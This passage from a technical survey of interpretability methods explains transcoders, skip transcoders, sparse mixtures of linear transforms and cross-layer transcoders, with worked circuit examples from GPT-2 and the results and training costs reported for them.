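This gives, in order, an opening parenthesis, three unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon. The researchers guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons inside citations in parentheses. They tried a second prompt, which gave a similar pattern and a feature with "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer" among its top de-embeddings. They looked at the texts only after this. Prompt 5701 contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the feature's other top examples also included semicolons in citations.

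This success depended partly on a loophole in the rules. Layer-0 features tend to respond to single tokens, so a list of the ones active on a prompt reveals much of its text. The researchers could almost read the semicolon, the year and the parenthesis from such a list. They recognized the problem and ran most of their case studies under a stricter rule, which barred them from using any information about which layer-0 features were active on a prompt. They could still look up a deeper feature's fixed connections to layer 0, because those don't depend on the prompt.

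The citation example shows that a circuit can contain enough information to identify a feature, even though the method leaves out how attention patterns arise. But Dunefsky and colleagues did only nine such case studies, and for feature 355 they checked their guess against the texts that activate it most strongly. A correct guess about those texts doesn't show that the circuit accounts for the feature's weaker activations.

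### The greater-than circuit

The last test concerned a behaviour of the whole model. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, had studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32. If the first year ends in the digits $s$ and the model gives the two-digit number $y$ the probability $p_y$, they score the model by

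$$\sum_{y>s}p_y\;-\;\sum_{y\le s}p_y$$

The score is 1 if all the probability goes to later years, and −1 if it all goes to the same year or earlier ones. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 on 10,000 such sentences.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the parts of the model responsible. They ran the model on the original sentence but gave one component the input it would have had if the first year ended in 01, and they let this change reach the output only along a chosen path. If the score fell, that path mattered. They found that several attention heads, including head 1 of layer 9, carry information about the first year to the end of the sentence, and that MLP layers 8 to 11 then raise the logits of later years. A circuit made of these parts kept about 90% of the original score when the rest of the model received the 01 input.

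They found no single neuron in MLP layer 10 that computes "greater than", and explained why none could. A neuron always adds the same output vector, scaled up or down by its activation, so it favours the same years every time. The right set of years changes with the sentence, so several neurons have to combine. The ten most important of the layer's 3,072 neurons together produced a rough version of the right pattern, and adding more made it sharper.

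A transcoder feature also has one fixed output vector, so it has the same limitation. The hope was that fewer features than neurons would be enough. For example, a feature might be active when the first year ends in any number from 30 to 39 and raise the logits of all numbers from 40 up. In a sentence with 1737, it would favour every correct number except 38 and 39. A handful of such features could approximately cover the century.

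Dunefsky and colleagues first searched a single prompt and found that features in MLP layer 10 made large contributions. Earlier features had activated these through head 1 of layer 9, which agreed with the original study. The researchers then used all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", with YY from 00 to 99, and looked at the layer-10 features whose activations varied most across them. The strongest fixed connections to these features through the same head came from layer-0 features with two-digit numbers among their top de-embeddings. The researchers hadn't fully expected this, since the fixed weights contain no information about the prompts and only 100 of the model's 50,000 or so tokens are two-digit numbers.

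They also computed each feature's effect on the answer. If $u_y$ is the vector that the model's final matrix uses to score the number $y$, then feature $i$ directly changes that number's logit by $z_i\,(d_i\cdot u_y)$, ignoring normalization. For each of the three features with the most variable activations, the de-embedding was highest for numbers where the feature raises the logits of larger numbers and lowers those of smaller ones. This is close to the pattern in the example above.

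Dunefsky and colleagues then compared the transcoder's features with the layer's neurons. They ranked both by how much their activations varied over the 100 prompts, kept the top $k$ of one kind, set the rest to zero, and measured the score for each $k$ from 1 to 100. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, and many more neurons were needed to match it.

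The score dropped sharply at the 24th feature, number 5315. This feature raises the logits of all two-digit numbers by similar amounts, which the researchers suggested might explain the drop. That explanation seems incomplete, because adding exactly the same amount to every number's logit would keep their probabilities in the same proportions and raise their combined share, increasing a positive score. The drop could come from the small differences between the amounts, or from the feature's effect on MLP layer 11 and the final normalization. The transcoder did better without feature 5315 but still fell short of the original layer.

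This result has several limitations. The researchers could identify feature 5315 as harmful only because they knew the right answers, which is seldom possible when a circuit is unknown. Ranking units by how much their activations vary also ignores how strongly each one affects the answer. Hanna and colleagues had ranked neurons by that effect, and doing so here might have improved the neurons' results. MLP layer 10 also made only a modest contribution, because other layers do part of the same work. All the scores that Dunefsky and colleagues plotted lie roughly between 0.65 and 0.85, including the one with the layer removed entirely. The transcoder gave a shorter description of the layer than these neurons did, but only for this one task. More recent work compares the two more widely, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in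 disguise".

### A first look at a larger model

Dunefsky and colleagues measured loss and the greater-than score with only one MLP layer replaced, so their results did not show how errors would build up if every layer were replaced. The largest model they tested had 1.4 billion parameters, and they traced circuits for nine features and one behaviour with a known answer. They wrote that more systematic analysis would strengthen their results.

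In August 2024, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, along with one set of transcoders for the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B, a somewhat larger model with 26 layers and about 2.6 billion parameters. They used JumpReLU and a direct penalty on L0 for both kinds of network, and trained the transcoders almost exactly as they had trained SAEs on the MLP outputs. Because a transcoder's input and output belong to different spaces, they no longer initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder or subtracted the decoder's bias from the input.

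The result went the other way. At the same L0, replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder raised the model's loss by more than using an SAE on the layer's output did. Lieberum and colleagues pointed out that this reversed the trend from GPT-2 small, and they gave several possible reasons:

- Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger models or newer designs. Gemma 2 has gated MLP layers, which GPT-2 lacks.
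- JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders.
- Their transcoder code, or the SAE code behind the earlier comparison, may have contained errors.
- Other training details may have favoured SAEs this time. By 2024, SAE researchers had ways to prevent dead features, meaning features that are never active, and the earlier comparison had used none of them.

The experiment can't separate these reasons because the model, activation function, training and transcoder width all changed at once. The Gemma Scope transcoders listed in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) have about 16,000 features per layer, a quarter as many as Dunefsky and colleagues used for the smaller Pythia-1.4B.

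The last reason on the list is especially important because it concerns the quality of the SAEs in the first comparison, which already had a learning rate chosen for transcoders. Stronger SAEs might have reversed the result on the small models too. The 2024 evidence therefore did not settle whether transcoders were at least as accurate as SAEs, and researchers took up the comparison again in 2025.

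The reversal matters less for circuit analysis. Even a perfectly accurate SAE on the MLP's output doesn't provide fixed weights from earlier features through the layer, so a researcher who wants those weights might accept a somewhat higher loss from a transcoder. The acceptable loss depends on what the transcoder gets wrong, and Dunefsky and colleagues left comparing the two methods' errors to future work.

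## Skip transcoders: adding a linear path around the sparse features (2025)

On Gemma 2 2B, transcoders had raised the loss more than SAEs did, and the Gemma Scope experiment couldn't show why. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) pointed to a limit in the transcoder's design. A transcoder with few active features can respond to small input changes in only a few directions, while an ordinary MLP layer can respond in many. They added one matrix to the transcoder to address this limit.

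### Why few features mean a low rank

Let $A$ be the set of features active on some input. As long as the input changes too little to switch a feature on or off, the transcoder is a linear map plus a constant:

$$\text{TC}(x) = \sum_{i\in A} d_i\,(e_i\cdot x + b_i) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i\in A} d_i\,e_i^{\top}$$

The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian, whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the rate at which output coordinate $a$ changes with input coordinate $b$. The rank of $J$ is the number of independent directions in which small input changes can move the output. Each active feature adds a matrix of rank 1, so $k$ active features give a rank of at most $k$. Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. If a transcoder for one of its layers has $k=32$, small input changes at right angles to the 32 active encoder vectors don't affect its output.

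A classic MLP layer has the Jacobian

$$J_{\text{MLP}}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_{\text{in}}x)\big)\,W_{\text{in}}$$

The MLP's Jacobian is also a sum of rank-1 terms, one for each neuron with a nonzero slope, but it has far more terms. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the Jacobian can reach full rank with only a quarter of the neurons active.

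The difference matters a lot if the layer does something simple to the whole stream, but little if the layer's map is strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Suppose an MLP layer with 1,000 input dimensions halves its input and adds a few sparse corrections that each depend on one concept. If the input coordinates are independent and normally distributed, a transcoder could have two features for each coordinate, one for positive and one for negative values. With $k=32$ it would reproduce the 32 largest coordinates, which account for about 20% of the variance. That leaves an FVU of about 0.8, with no active features left for the corrections.

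Real inputs have more structure than this. If the stream at some position is a sum of 20 concepts, a transcoder can learn one feature per concept that applies the linear map to it. But it then uses 20 active features for work that a single matrix could do for every input.

### The skip transcoder

A skip transcoder contains that matrix:

$$f(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

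In the example, $W_{\text{skip}}$ can do the halving, so the sparse features can be used for the corrections. The Jacobian becomes $W_{\text{skip}} + \sum_{i\in A} d_i e_i^{\top}$, which can have full rank no matter how small $k$ is.

Training starts with $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and $b_{\text{dec}}$ at the mean of the MLP's outputs, so the network initially outputs that mean for every input. The loss is only the squared error. $W_{\text{skip}}$ adds few parameters. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) trained skip transcoders on Llama 3.2 3B for comparison in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, and the matrix raised the parameter count per layer from 604 million to 614 million.

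How much the linear path helps depends on how close to linear the MLP layers are. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) measured this by replacing one MLP layer at a time with its best linear fit and recording the increase in perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss.

| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Costliest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
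| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

The GPT-2 Medium row leaves out the first layer, where Balogh describes the increase in perplexity as catastrophic. In the rows with low figures, a linear map may look good because the layer contributes little to the model's predictions. A 1.6% rise in perplexity is a rise of about 0.016 in loss, and in the 2024 tests on other small models, replacing a layer's output with its mean raised loss by only about 0.1 or less. The high figures are easier to interpret because they show layers for which no single linear map is enough.

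Better evidence for the "linear plus sparse corrections" picture is that the linear map made almost no difference at most token positions but made predictions much worse at a small share of them. In GPT-2, a simple classifier could send 25% to 56% of a layer's inputs through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Which positions needed the full layer depended on context. Balogh listed the tokens that seemed to need it in one set of Wikipedia articles, but how much the linear map hurt predictions at those tokens had almost no correlation with how much it did so at the same tokens in other articles.

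### What the 2025 comparison found

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, with $k$ between 32 and 128. They trained on 8 billion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as Dunefsky and colleagues did. They also replaced the human rater with language models, which made it practical to score many more features.

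The scoring starts with an explainer model, which reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short explanation of the feature. A scorer model then uses that explanation to make predictions in two tests, which EleutherAI, the research group behind the scoring software, calls detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature.

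Both kinds of transcoder scored higher on average than SAEs. The blind human ratings of 2024 had been too close to separate transcoders from SAEs, so this was the first good evidence that transcoder features are easier to explain. Adding the skip path did not lower the scores.

The plain transcoder had a mixed record on accuracy. On Pythia-160M it increased the model's loss by more than the SAE did, so the SAE's advantage in Gemma Scope was not specific to Gemma 2 or to gated MLP layers. The skip transcoder did better. On Gemma 2 2B, it raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for the SAE. Because the skip path removes the cases where transcoders reconstruct worse than SAEs, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders* recommends skip transcoders over SAEs, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopted them.

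The methods differed little on two further tests, sparse probing and feature absorption. Sparse probing checks whether one feature or a handful of them can predict a label, such as the topic of a text. Feature absorption occurs when a more specific feature takes the place of a general one that should be active, for example when a feature for words that begin with S does not activate on "snake". The skip path makes the reconstruction more accurate, but neither test gave evidence that it changes which concepts the features represent.

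### What the skip path leaves unexplained

Part of the improvement comes from moving computation out of the sparse features and into a dense matrix that nobody has interpreted. For Gemma 2 2B, that matrix has about 5.3 million entries per layer, and it acts on every token. The explanation scores cover only the features, so they can't reveal a problem with the matrix.

Paulo and colleagues reply that circuit analysis can handle linear paths. The algebra supports them. If feature $i$ writes to the stream before some layer and feature $j$ reads from it afterwards, the contribution of $i$ to $j$ through that layer's skip matrix is

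$$z_i\times\big(e_j\cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i\big)$$

again leaving normalization aside. This has the same form as a path through an attention head, but without the attention weight, so the second factor is fixed for all texts. Take the earlier pair of features with decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and encoder vector $(0.5, 1.0)$, whose direct weight was 1.1. If the skip matrix of a layer between them turns the decoder vector into $(-0.8, -0.3)$, the path through it has a weight of $-0.8\times0.5-0.3\times1.0=-0.7$. The total falls to 0.4, and an activation of 3 contributes 1.2 instead of 3.3.

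The calculation is exact, but the layer in between removed almost two thirds of the earlier feature's effect, and none of that layer's features reflect this. A researcher would see a weak link between two features and would have to inspect the matrix to learn that an MLP layer had weakened it.

A skip path can also assign an effect to an input that has no effect in the real layer. Suppose a neuron outputs $\text{ReLU}(u)$, where $u$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the transcoder has no feature for it. The best linear substitute is $0.5u+0.40$, which has an FVU of 0.27. When $u=-2$, the neuron is off, and small changes in $u$ don't affect its output. The substitute outputs $-0.6$, the sum of $-1$ from $u$ and $0.40$ from the constant. With enough features, training can correct such errors, but some features would then serve only to cancel part of the skip path's output.

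Switching off all the sparse features and measuring the loss with the matrix alone would show how much the skip path contributes. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), which used a skip transcoder for one layer of Pythia-160M, left a deeper analysis of the skip connection to future work. Balogh's figures give indirect evidence for that model. A linear map alone raised perplexity by at least 8.6% in each of the five layers tested, so the sparse features must contribute substantially. In many layers of GPT-2, they have much less to add to the linear map.

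The same uncertainty affects later evidence for skip paths. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemma Scope 2* that with skip paths, fewer features accounted for a given share of the influence in a circuit. But this would also happen if some of the influence now ran through the skip path's matrix, which has no features to count.

### Cheaper encoders from product keys

Wider transcoders need more compute mainly because of their encoders. With TopK, the decoder processes only the $k$ active features, but the encoder must score every feature to find them. EleutherAI tried to reduce this computation with product keys, an existing method for searching large memories quickly.

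A product-key transcoder has two small encoders instead of one large one. Each feature corresponds to a pair of units, one from each encoder, and its score is the sum of the two units' scores. Two encoders with 256 units each cover $256\times256=65{,}536$ features with 512 encoder vectors. To find the $k$ highest-scoring features, the network takes the top $k$ units from each encoder, forms all $k^2$ pairs, and keeps the best $k$. This finds the same features as a full search, because a pair can't be among the best $k$ if either unit is outside its encoder's top $k$.

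The features lose some freedom in exchange. Each encoder vector is the sum of two vectors, each shared by 256 features. For example, changing the first vector to make one feature more sensitive to semicolons also makes the other 255 features that use it more sensitive to them.

EleutherAI compared product-key skip transcoders with ordinary ones on three layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. The product-key version could have up to four times as many features and still train faster, and at some sizes it reached a similar FVU in less time. At the largest size, with 512 features per input dimension, it took longer to train than ordinary skip transcoders that had a lower FVU. The advantage at smaller sizes also varied between layers, and the researchers were unsure whether the method was worth using.

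The product-key version's features scored slightly higher on detection and fuzzing, in a sample of 200 per transcoder. Features that share an encoder unit also tended to have similar explanations, so researchers can use the shared units to group features. All the training runs were short, at 0.3 billion tokens, but the trends suggested that longer training would not close the product-key version's accuracy gap.

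### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

A skip transcoder applies the same skip matrix to every token. Its Jacobian can have full rank, but the Jacobians for two tokens differ by a matrix of rank at most $2k$, because only the sparse features change. If an MLP layer rotates a large part of the stream in one context and leaves it unchanged in another, a single skip matrix can't represent both.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary update Anthropic published in 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues made the matrices themselves sparse. They started from a problem with addition. Transcoders had learned features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. If a model instead places the ten digits around a circle, adding 3 is a rotation by 108 degrees, whatever the starting digit. A transcoder might need ten features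 for "add 3", one per starting digit, but one matrix would be enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a shift from extracting features to extracting transformations.

The replacement layer, called a MOLT, computes

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x$$

Each unit $t$, called a transform, has a factor $\phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)$ that works like a transcoder feature's activation and is zero on most inputs. When it is positive, $V_t$ projects the input down to a small number of dimensions $r_t$, and $U_t$ maps the result back to full width. Unlike a transcoder feature, a transform can write in different directions depending on the rest of the input. The sparsity penalty multiplies each activation by the size of its transform's matrix, just as transcoder penalties multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector.

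MOLTs did best on Claude 3.5 Haiku when they mixed transforms of different ranks. For every transform of rank 512 there were two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, so each group had about the same number of parameters. On the model's middle layer, MOLTs had a much lower squared error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and the same L0. The smallest MOLTs beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. The largest of those transcoders had about 10 million features, and transcoders seemed to stop improving at that scale, although Lindsey and colleagues note that poor tuning could be the reason.

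Comparing at equal L0 favors the transforms, because ten active transforms leave much more to explain than ten active features. With that mix of ranks, an average transform has as many parameters as about 83 transcoder features, and even the smallest kind can change the output along 32 directions.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the replacement reacts to changes in its input as the MLP does. For very small changes, this means comparing the two Jacobians. They flattened each matrix into one long vector and took the cosine similarity:

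$$\cos(J,\hat J) = \frac{\sum_{a,b} J_{ab}\,\hat J_{ab}}{\|J\|_F\,\|\hat J\|_F}$$

Here $J$ is the MLP's Jacobian, $\hat J$ is the replacement's, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is then averaged over many inputs. A value of 1 means that every small change has the same effect in both layers, up to an overall scale. FVU doesn't measure this, because two layers can give similar outputs on ordinary text and still react differently when an experimenter alters a feature.

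They ran this test on a smaller 18-layer model. At the same L0, the MOLTs' similarity was substantially higher than the transcoders'. It also stayed more stable as the replacements grew, while the transcoders' similarity seemed to fall. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the advantage to rank, because a few active transforms can produce a Jacobian with a rank far above L0.

Rank can't be the whole explanation. The limit depends on how many features are active, so it doesn't get tighter when a transcoder grows at a fixed L0, and something else must have caused the decline. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* offers a more direct check. If the MLP's Jacobian has singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which measure the strength of the map along its separate directions, the highest similarity that any matrix of rank $k$ can reach is

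$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}}$$

If all 2,560 directions in Gemma 3 4B were equally strong, a transcoder with 47 active features could reach a similarity of at most 0.14. Measured similarities were about 0.3, so the real map must be concentrated in fewer directions, making the rank limit less severe. Keeping the same number of the MLP's own most active neurons, which imposes the same rank limit, gave similarities 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders' in late layers. Transcoders therefore evidently fall short of what their rank allows, and nearly all of their similarity comes from features that match single neurons.

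Experiments with a related design suggest that rank matters for accuracy. Oldfield and colleagues developed the Mixture of Decoders, in which each active unit applies a full-rank matrix. To keep the number of parameters manageable, it builds each unit's matrix by rescaling the columns of one shared matrix. On four models with up to 3 billion parameters, it raised the loss less than transcoders and skip transcoders did at every sparsity tested. When they tried low-rank matrices with the same total number of parameters, the loss rose notably as the rank fell. However, the design's matrices act on a dense hidden layer as wide as the original MLP's, so it leaves even more computation uninterpreted than a skip path does.

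MOLTs are also harder to interpret than transcoders. The texts that activate a transform are about as easy to recognize as those that activate a transcoder feature. For example, one high-rank transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. But it is harder to tell what a transform does to its input, because it has no fixed output vector to inspect. Lindsey and colleagues used SAEs to find features before and after the layer, then labelled each link in a circuit with the transforms that carried it. Some of the labels made sense as operations, but many links ran through transforms for common words such as "is". In another case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a transform that was also about France, so the label added nothing to the features.

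## Cross-layer transcoders: features that write to every later layer (2025)

Skip transcoders and MOLTs improve the replacement for a single MLP layer, but tracing a behaviour through a whole model requires a replacement for every layer. When researchers train these replacements separately, features for the same concept tend to recur across layers. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes how the resulting circuit graphs can grow to hundreds of nodes, partly because many nodes are near-copies of one another. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can merge such copies into one feature that writes to many layers.

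### Why the same feature keeps coming back

The copies appear in transcoders because later MLP layers write the same concept to the residual stream again. A concept that the stream merely carries along needs no further features, because whatever a layer adds stays there until something cancels it, and a transcoder models only what its own MLP layer adds.

One likely reason is that the residual stream grows. Heimersheim and Turner found that the length of its vector increases exponentially from layer to layer in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, and Ameisen and colleagues saw the same in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. Each layer normalizes the stream before reading it, so a component of constant length has less and less influence. If the stream grows by 6% per layer, it doubles in about 12 layers, and a component of constant length that starts at 30% of the vector's length ends at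 15%. Heimersheim and Turner conjecture that this growth makes room for new information by drowning out old information instead of erasing it. The model then has to amplify anything that later layers still use.

Amplification multiplies the paths through a circuit when each layer has its own transcoder. Suppose the residual stream contains one unit of a "Copenhagen" direction, and each of three successive MLP layers doubles it, giving 2, 4 and then 8 units. The three transcoders each need a Copenhagen feature, and these features write 1, 2 and 4 units. Each feature responds to the original unit and to everything the earlier copies wrote. A "Denmark" feature in a later layer therefore receives 8 units along eight paths, one unit per path. One path is direct, three run through a single copy, three through two copies, and one through all three. With $k$ amplifying layers there are $2^k$ paths.

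Copies could also appear because several layers compute one feature together. Leaving attention and normalization aside, two successive MLP layers $f_1$ and $f_2$ turn the stream $x$ into

$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x+f_1(x)\big)$$

If $f_2$ barely depends on what $f_1$ wrote, the result is close to $x+f_1(x)+f_2(x)$, and the two layers work like two halves of one wider layer. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it could spread a single step over both layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, call this cross-layer superposition. Transcoders trained separately on each layer would each find a partial version of a feature spread this way.

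### Crosscoders

The same research note from Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, an SAE whose features span several layers. In its basic form, every feature reads from all the layers and writes to all of them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)}x^{(l)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat x^{(l)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(l)}z + b_{\text{dec}}^{(l)}$$

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two features that persist in the residual stream for five layers and combine in the third layer to form another feature. Separate SAEs at each layer would need 13 features to describe this (five for each of the two original features and three for the new one), while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

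They then trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss, so the layers evidently share a lot of structure. At large budgets, however, it needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. That loss penalized each feature for the sum of its decoder vectors' lengths across layers, so one feature that wrote to ten layers had little advantage over ten separate features. When Lindsey and colleagues instead counted each active feature once for the whole model, the crosscoder was much sparser than the SAEs at the same reconstruction error.

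Most crosscoder features were strongest in one layer and weaker before and after it, often fading gradually. This fits cross-layer superposition, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that it would also occur if one layer produced a feature and the next amplified it. The direction in which a feature wrote was more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but it still drifted substantially, even where the feature stayed strong. A design with one fixed direction per feature could not represent this drift.

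When each feature was restricted to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the window's width, from one layer to all 18, so no narrow window gave most of the benefit of the full width.

The basic crosscoder is also unsuitable for tracing, because a feature that reads from late layers and writes to early ones can't be a step in the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried causal versions, in which a feature reads from only one layer and writes to that layer and later ones. One version, which they called a cross-layer transcoder, read from the residual stream and predicted the outputs of the MLP layers. They said it could make circuits much shorter, but warned that the mechanism it described would probably differ from the model's own.

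### One encoder, many decoders

Ameisen and colleagues based their circuit-tracing method on this version in March 2025. A CLT for a model with $L$ layers has $L$ groups of features, one for each layer. The features of layer $l$ read the residual stream $x^{(l)}$ there:

$$z^{(l)} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)}x^{(l)}\big)$$

The CLT predicts the output of each MLP layer from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

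$$\hat y^{(l)} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(l'\to l)}\,z^{(l')}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{(l'\to l)}$ contains the decoder vectors that the features of layer $l'$ use to write to the output of layer $l$. In a model with three layers, a layer-1 feature has one encoder vector and three decoder vectors, a layer-2 feature has two decoder vectors, and a layer-3 feature has one. A feature's decoder vectors can point in different directions, which allows for the drift found with crosscoders. Because features from several layers contribute to the same output, all the features have to be trained together.

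A feature's activation doesn't change after its encoder computes it. If the Copenhagen feature in the example has an activation of 1 in the first of the three amplifying layers, its decoder vectors can have lengths of 1, 2 and 4, which makes the two later copies unnecessary. The Denmark feature still receives 8 units, 1 along a direct path and 7 along a path through the Copenhagen feature. If each path counts in proportion to the units it carries, the average path now has about 1.9 links instead of 2.5.

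The fixed weight between two features works as it did for per-layer transcoders, except that several decoder vectors contribute to it. If feature $i$ reads at layer $l_i$ and feature $j$ at a later layer $l_j$, the weight is

$$w_{ij} = e_j\cdot\sum_{l=l_i}^{l_j-1} d_i^{(l)}$$

where $d_i^{(l)}$ is the vector that feature $i$ writes to the output of layer $l$. The sum stops before $l_j$ because that layer's MLP writes only after feature $j$ has read the stream. In the example, the weight from Copenhagen to Denmark is $1+2+4=7$ if the Denmark feature's encoder vector has length 1 and points along the Copenhagen direction. A similar feature that read the stream just before the third amplifying layer would have a weight of 3.

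A feature doesn't have to write to every layer it can reach, because training can leave some of its decoder vectors close to zero. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features contributed mainly to one or a few layers, others had strong outputs all the way to the last layer, and most were somewhere in between.

### The training loss

The first part of the loss is the squared error, added up over all the layers:

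$$\mathcal L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|\hat y^{(l)}-y^{(l)}\big\|^2$$

Layers with longer output vectors would dominate this sum. When Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base for *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), they avoided this by first rescaling every layer's inputs and outputs to the same average length.

Ameisen and colleagues' second term penalizes activity:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{(l)}\|\,z_i^{(l)}\big)$$

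Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The vector $W_{\text{dec},i}^{(l)}$ joins all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end, so its length is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Multiplying by this length closes the rescaling loophole described earlier.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, makes the penalty behave more like a count of active features. It is almost equal to its input when the input is small, so weak activations are penalized about as much as under an L1 penalty, but it levels off at 1 as the input grows. With $c=1$ and a decoder length of 1, an activation of 0.1 adds about $0.1\lambda$ to the loss, an activation of 3 adds $0.995\lambda$, and an activation of 6 adds almost exactly $\lambda$. Doubling a strong activation therefore barely increases the penalty, which largely removes the shrinkage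 that an L1 penalty causes.

This penalty also favours merging copies of a feature into one. Suppose 16 layers each write the same concept with a decoder vector of length 1, and $c$ times the activation is 0.5. Sixteen separate features would add $16\tanh(0.5)\lambda\approx7.4\lambda$ to the loss. A single feature with all 16 decoder vectors has a joined length of $\sqrt{16}=4$ and would add only $\tanh(2)\lambda\approx0.96\lambda$. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that this lower penalty may also reward shortcuts that the model doesn't take.

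### What the extra decoders cost

A cross-layer transcoder for a model with $L$ layers has $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, because each layer's features have a separate matrix for that layer and for every later one. The number of matrices therefore grows with the square of the model's depth, whereas per-layer transcoders have $L$ in total.

For a model with 16 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions and 65,536 features per layer, each encoder or decoder matrix has $65{,}536\times2{,}048\approx134$ million entries. The 16 encoders have about 2.1 billion parameters. Per-layer transcoders would have another 2.1 billion in their decoders, but the CLT has 136 decoder matrices with 18.3 billion parameters. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT of this size on Llama 3.2 1B, so it was more than ten times as large as the entire model. A CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, requires 666 decoder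 matrices.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features in total on the 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest runs used about 3 billion and 16 billion tokens respectively. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because this gave readable circuits in early experiments. On the research model, one sparsity penalty worked for all sizes, but on Haiku they had to raise it for larger CLTs to stop L0 from growing. They shuffled the training data token by token, because leaving neighbouring tokens together made the results significantly worse.

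For others who might want to train a CLT, they estimated the cost for two of Google's open models, assuming that the hardware runs at half its maximum speed:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8\times10^{20}$ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9\times10^{21}$ | 3,844 |

One can check the order of magnitude from the parameter count. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions. Each feature has one encoder vector and an average of 13.5 decoder vectors, so 2 million features have about 67 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training on a billion tokens takes about $4\times10^{20}$ operations.

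Smaller research groups may need more GPU hours than estimated. Draye and colleagues trained their CLT on 300 million tokens in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU hours. By the same rule, the run should have needed about a tenth of the operations in the Gemma 2 2B estimate, but it took about two thirds of the GPU hours. Training also requires storing the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer. For this run they took up about 20 terabytes, which Draye and colleagues compressed to around 4.

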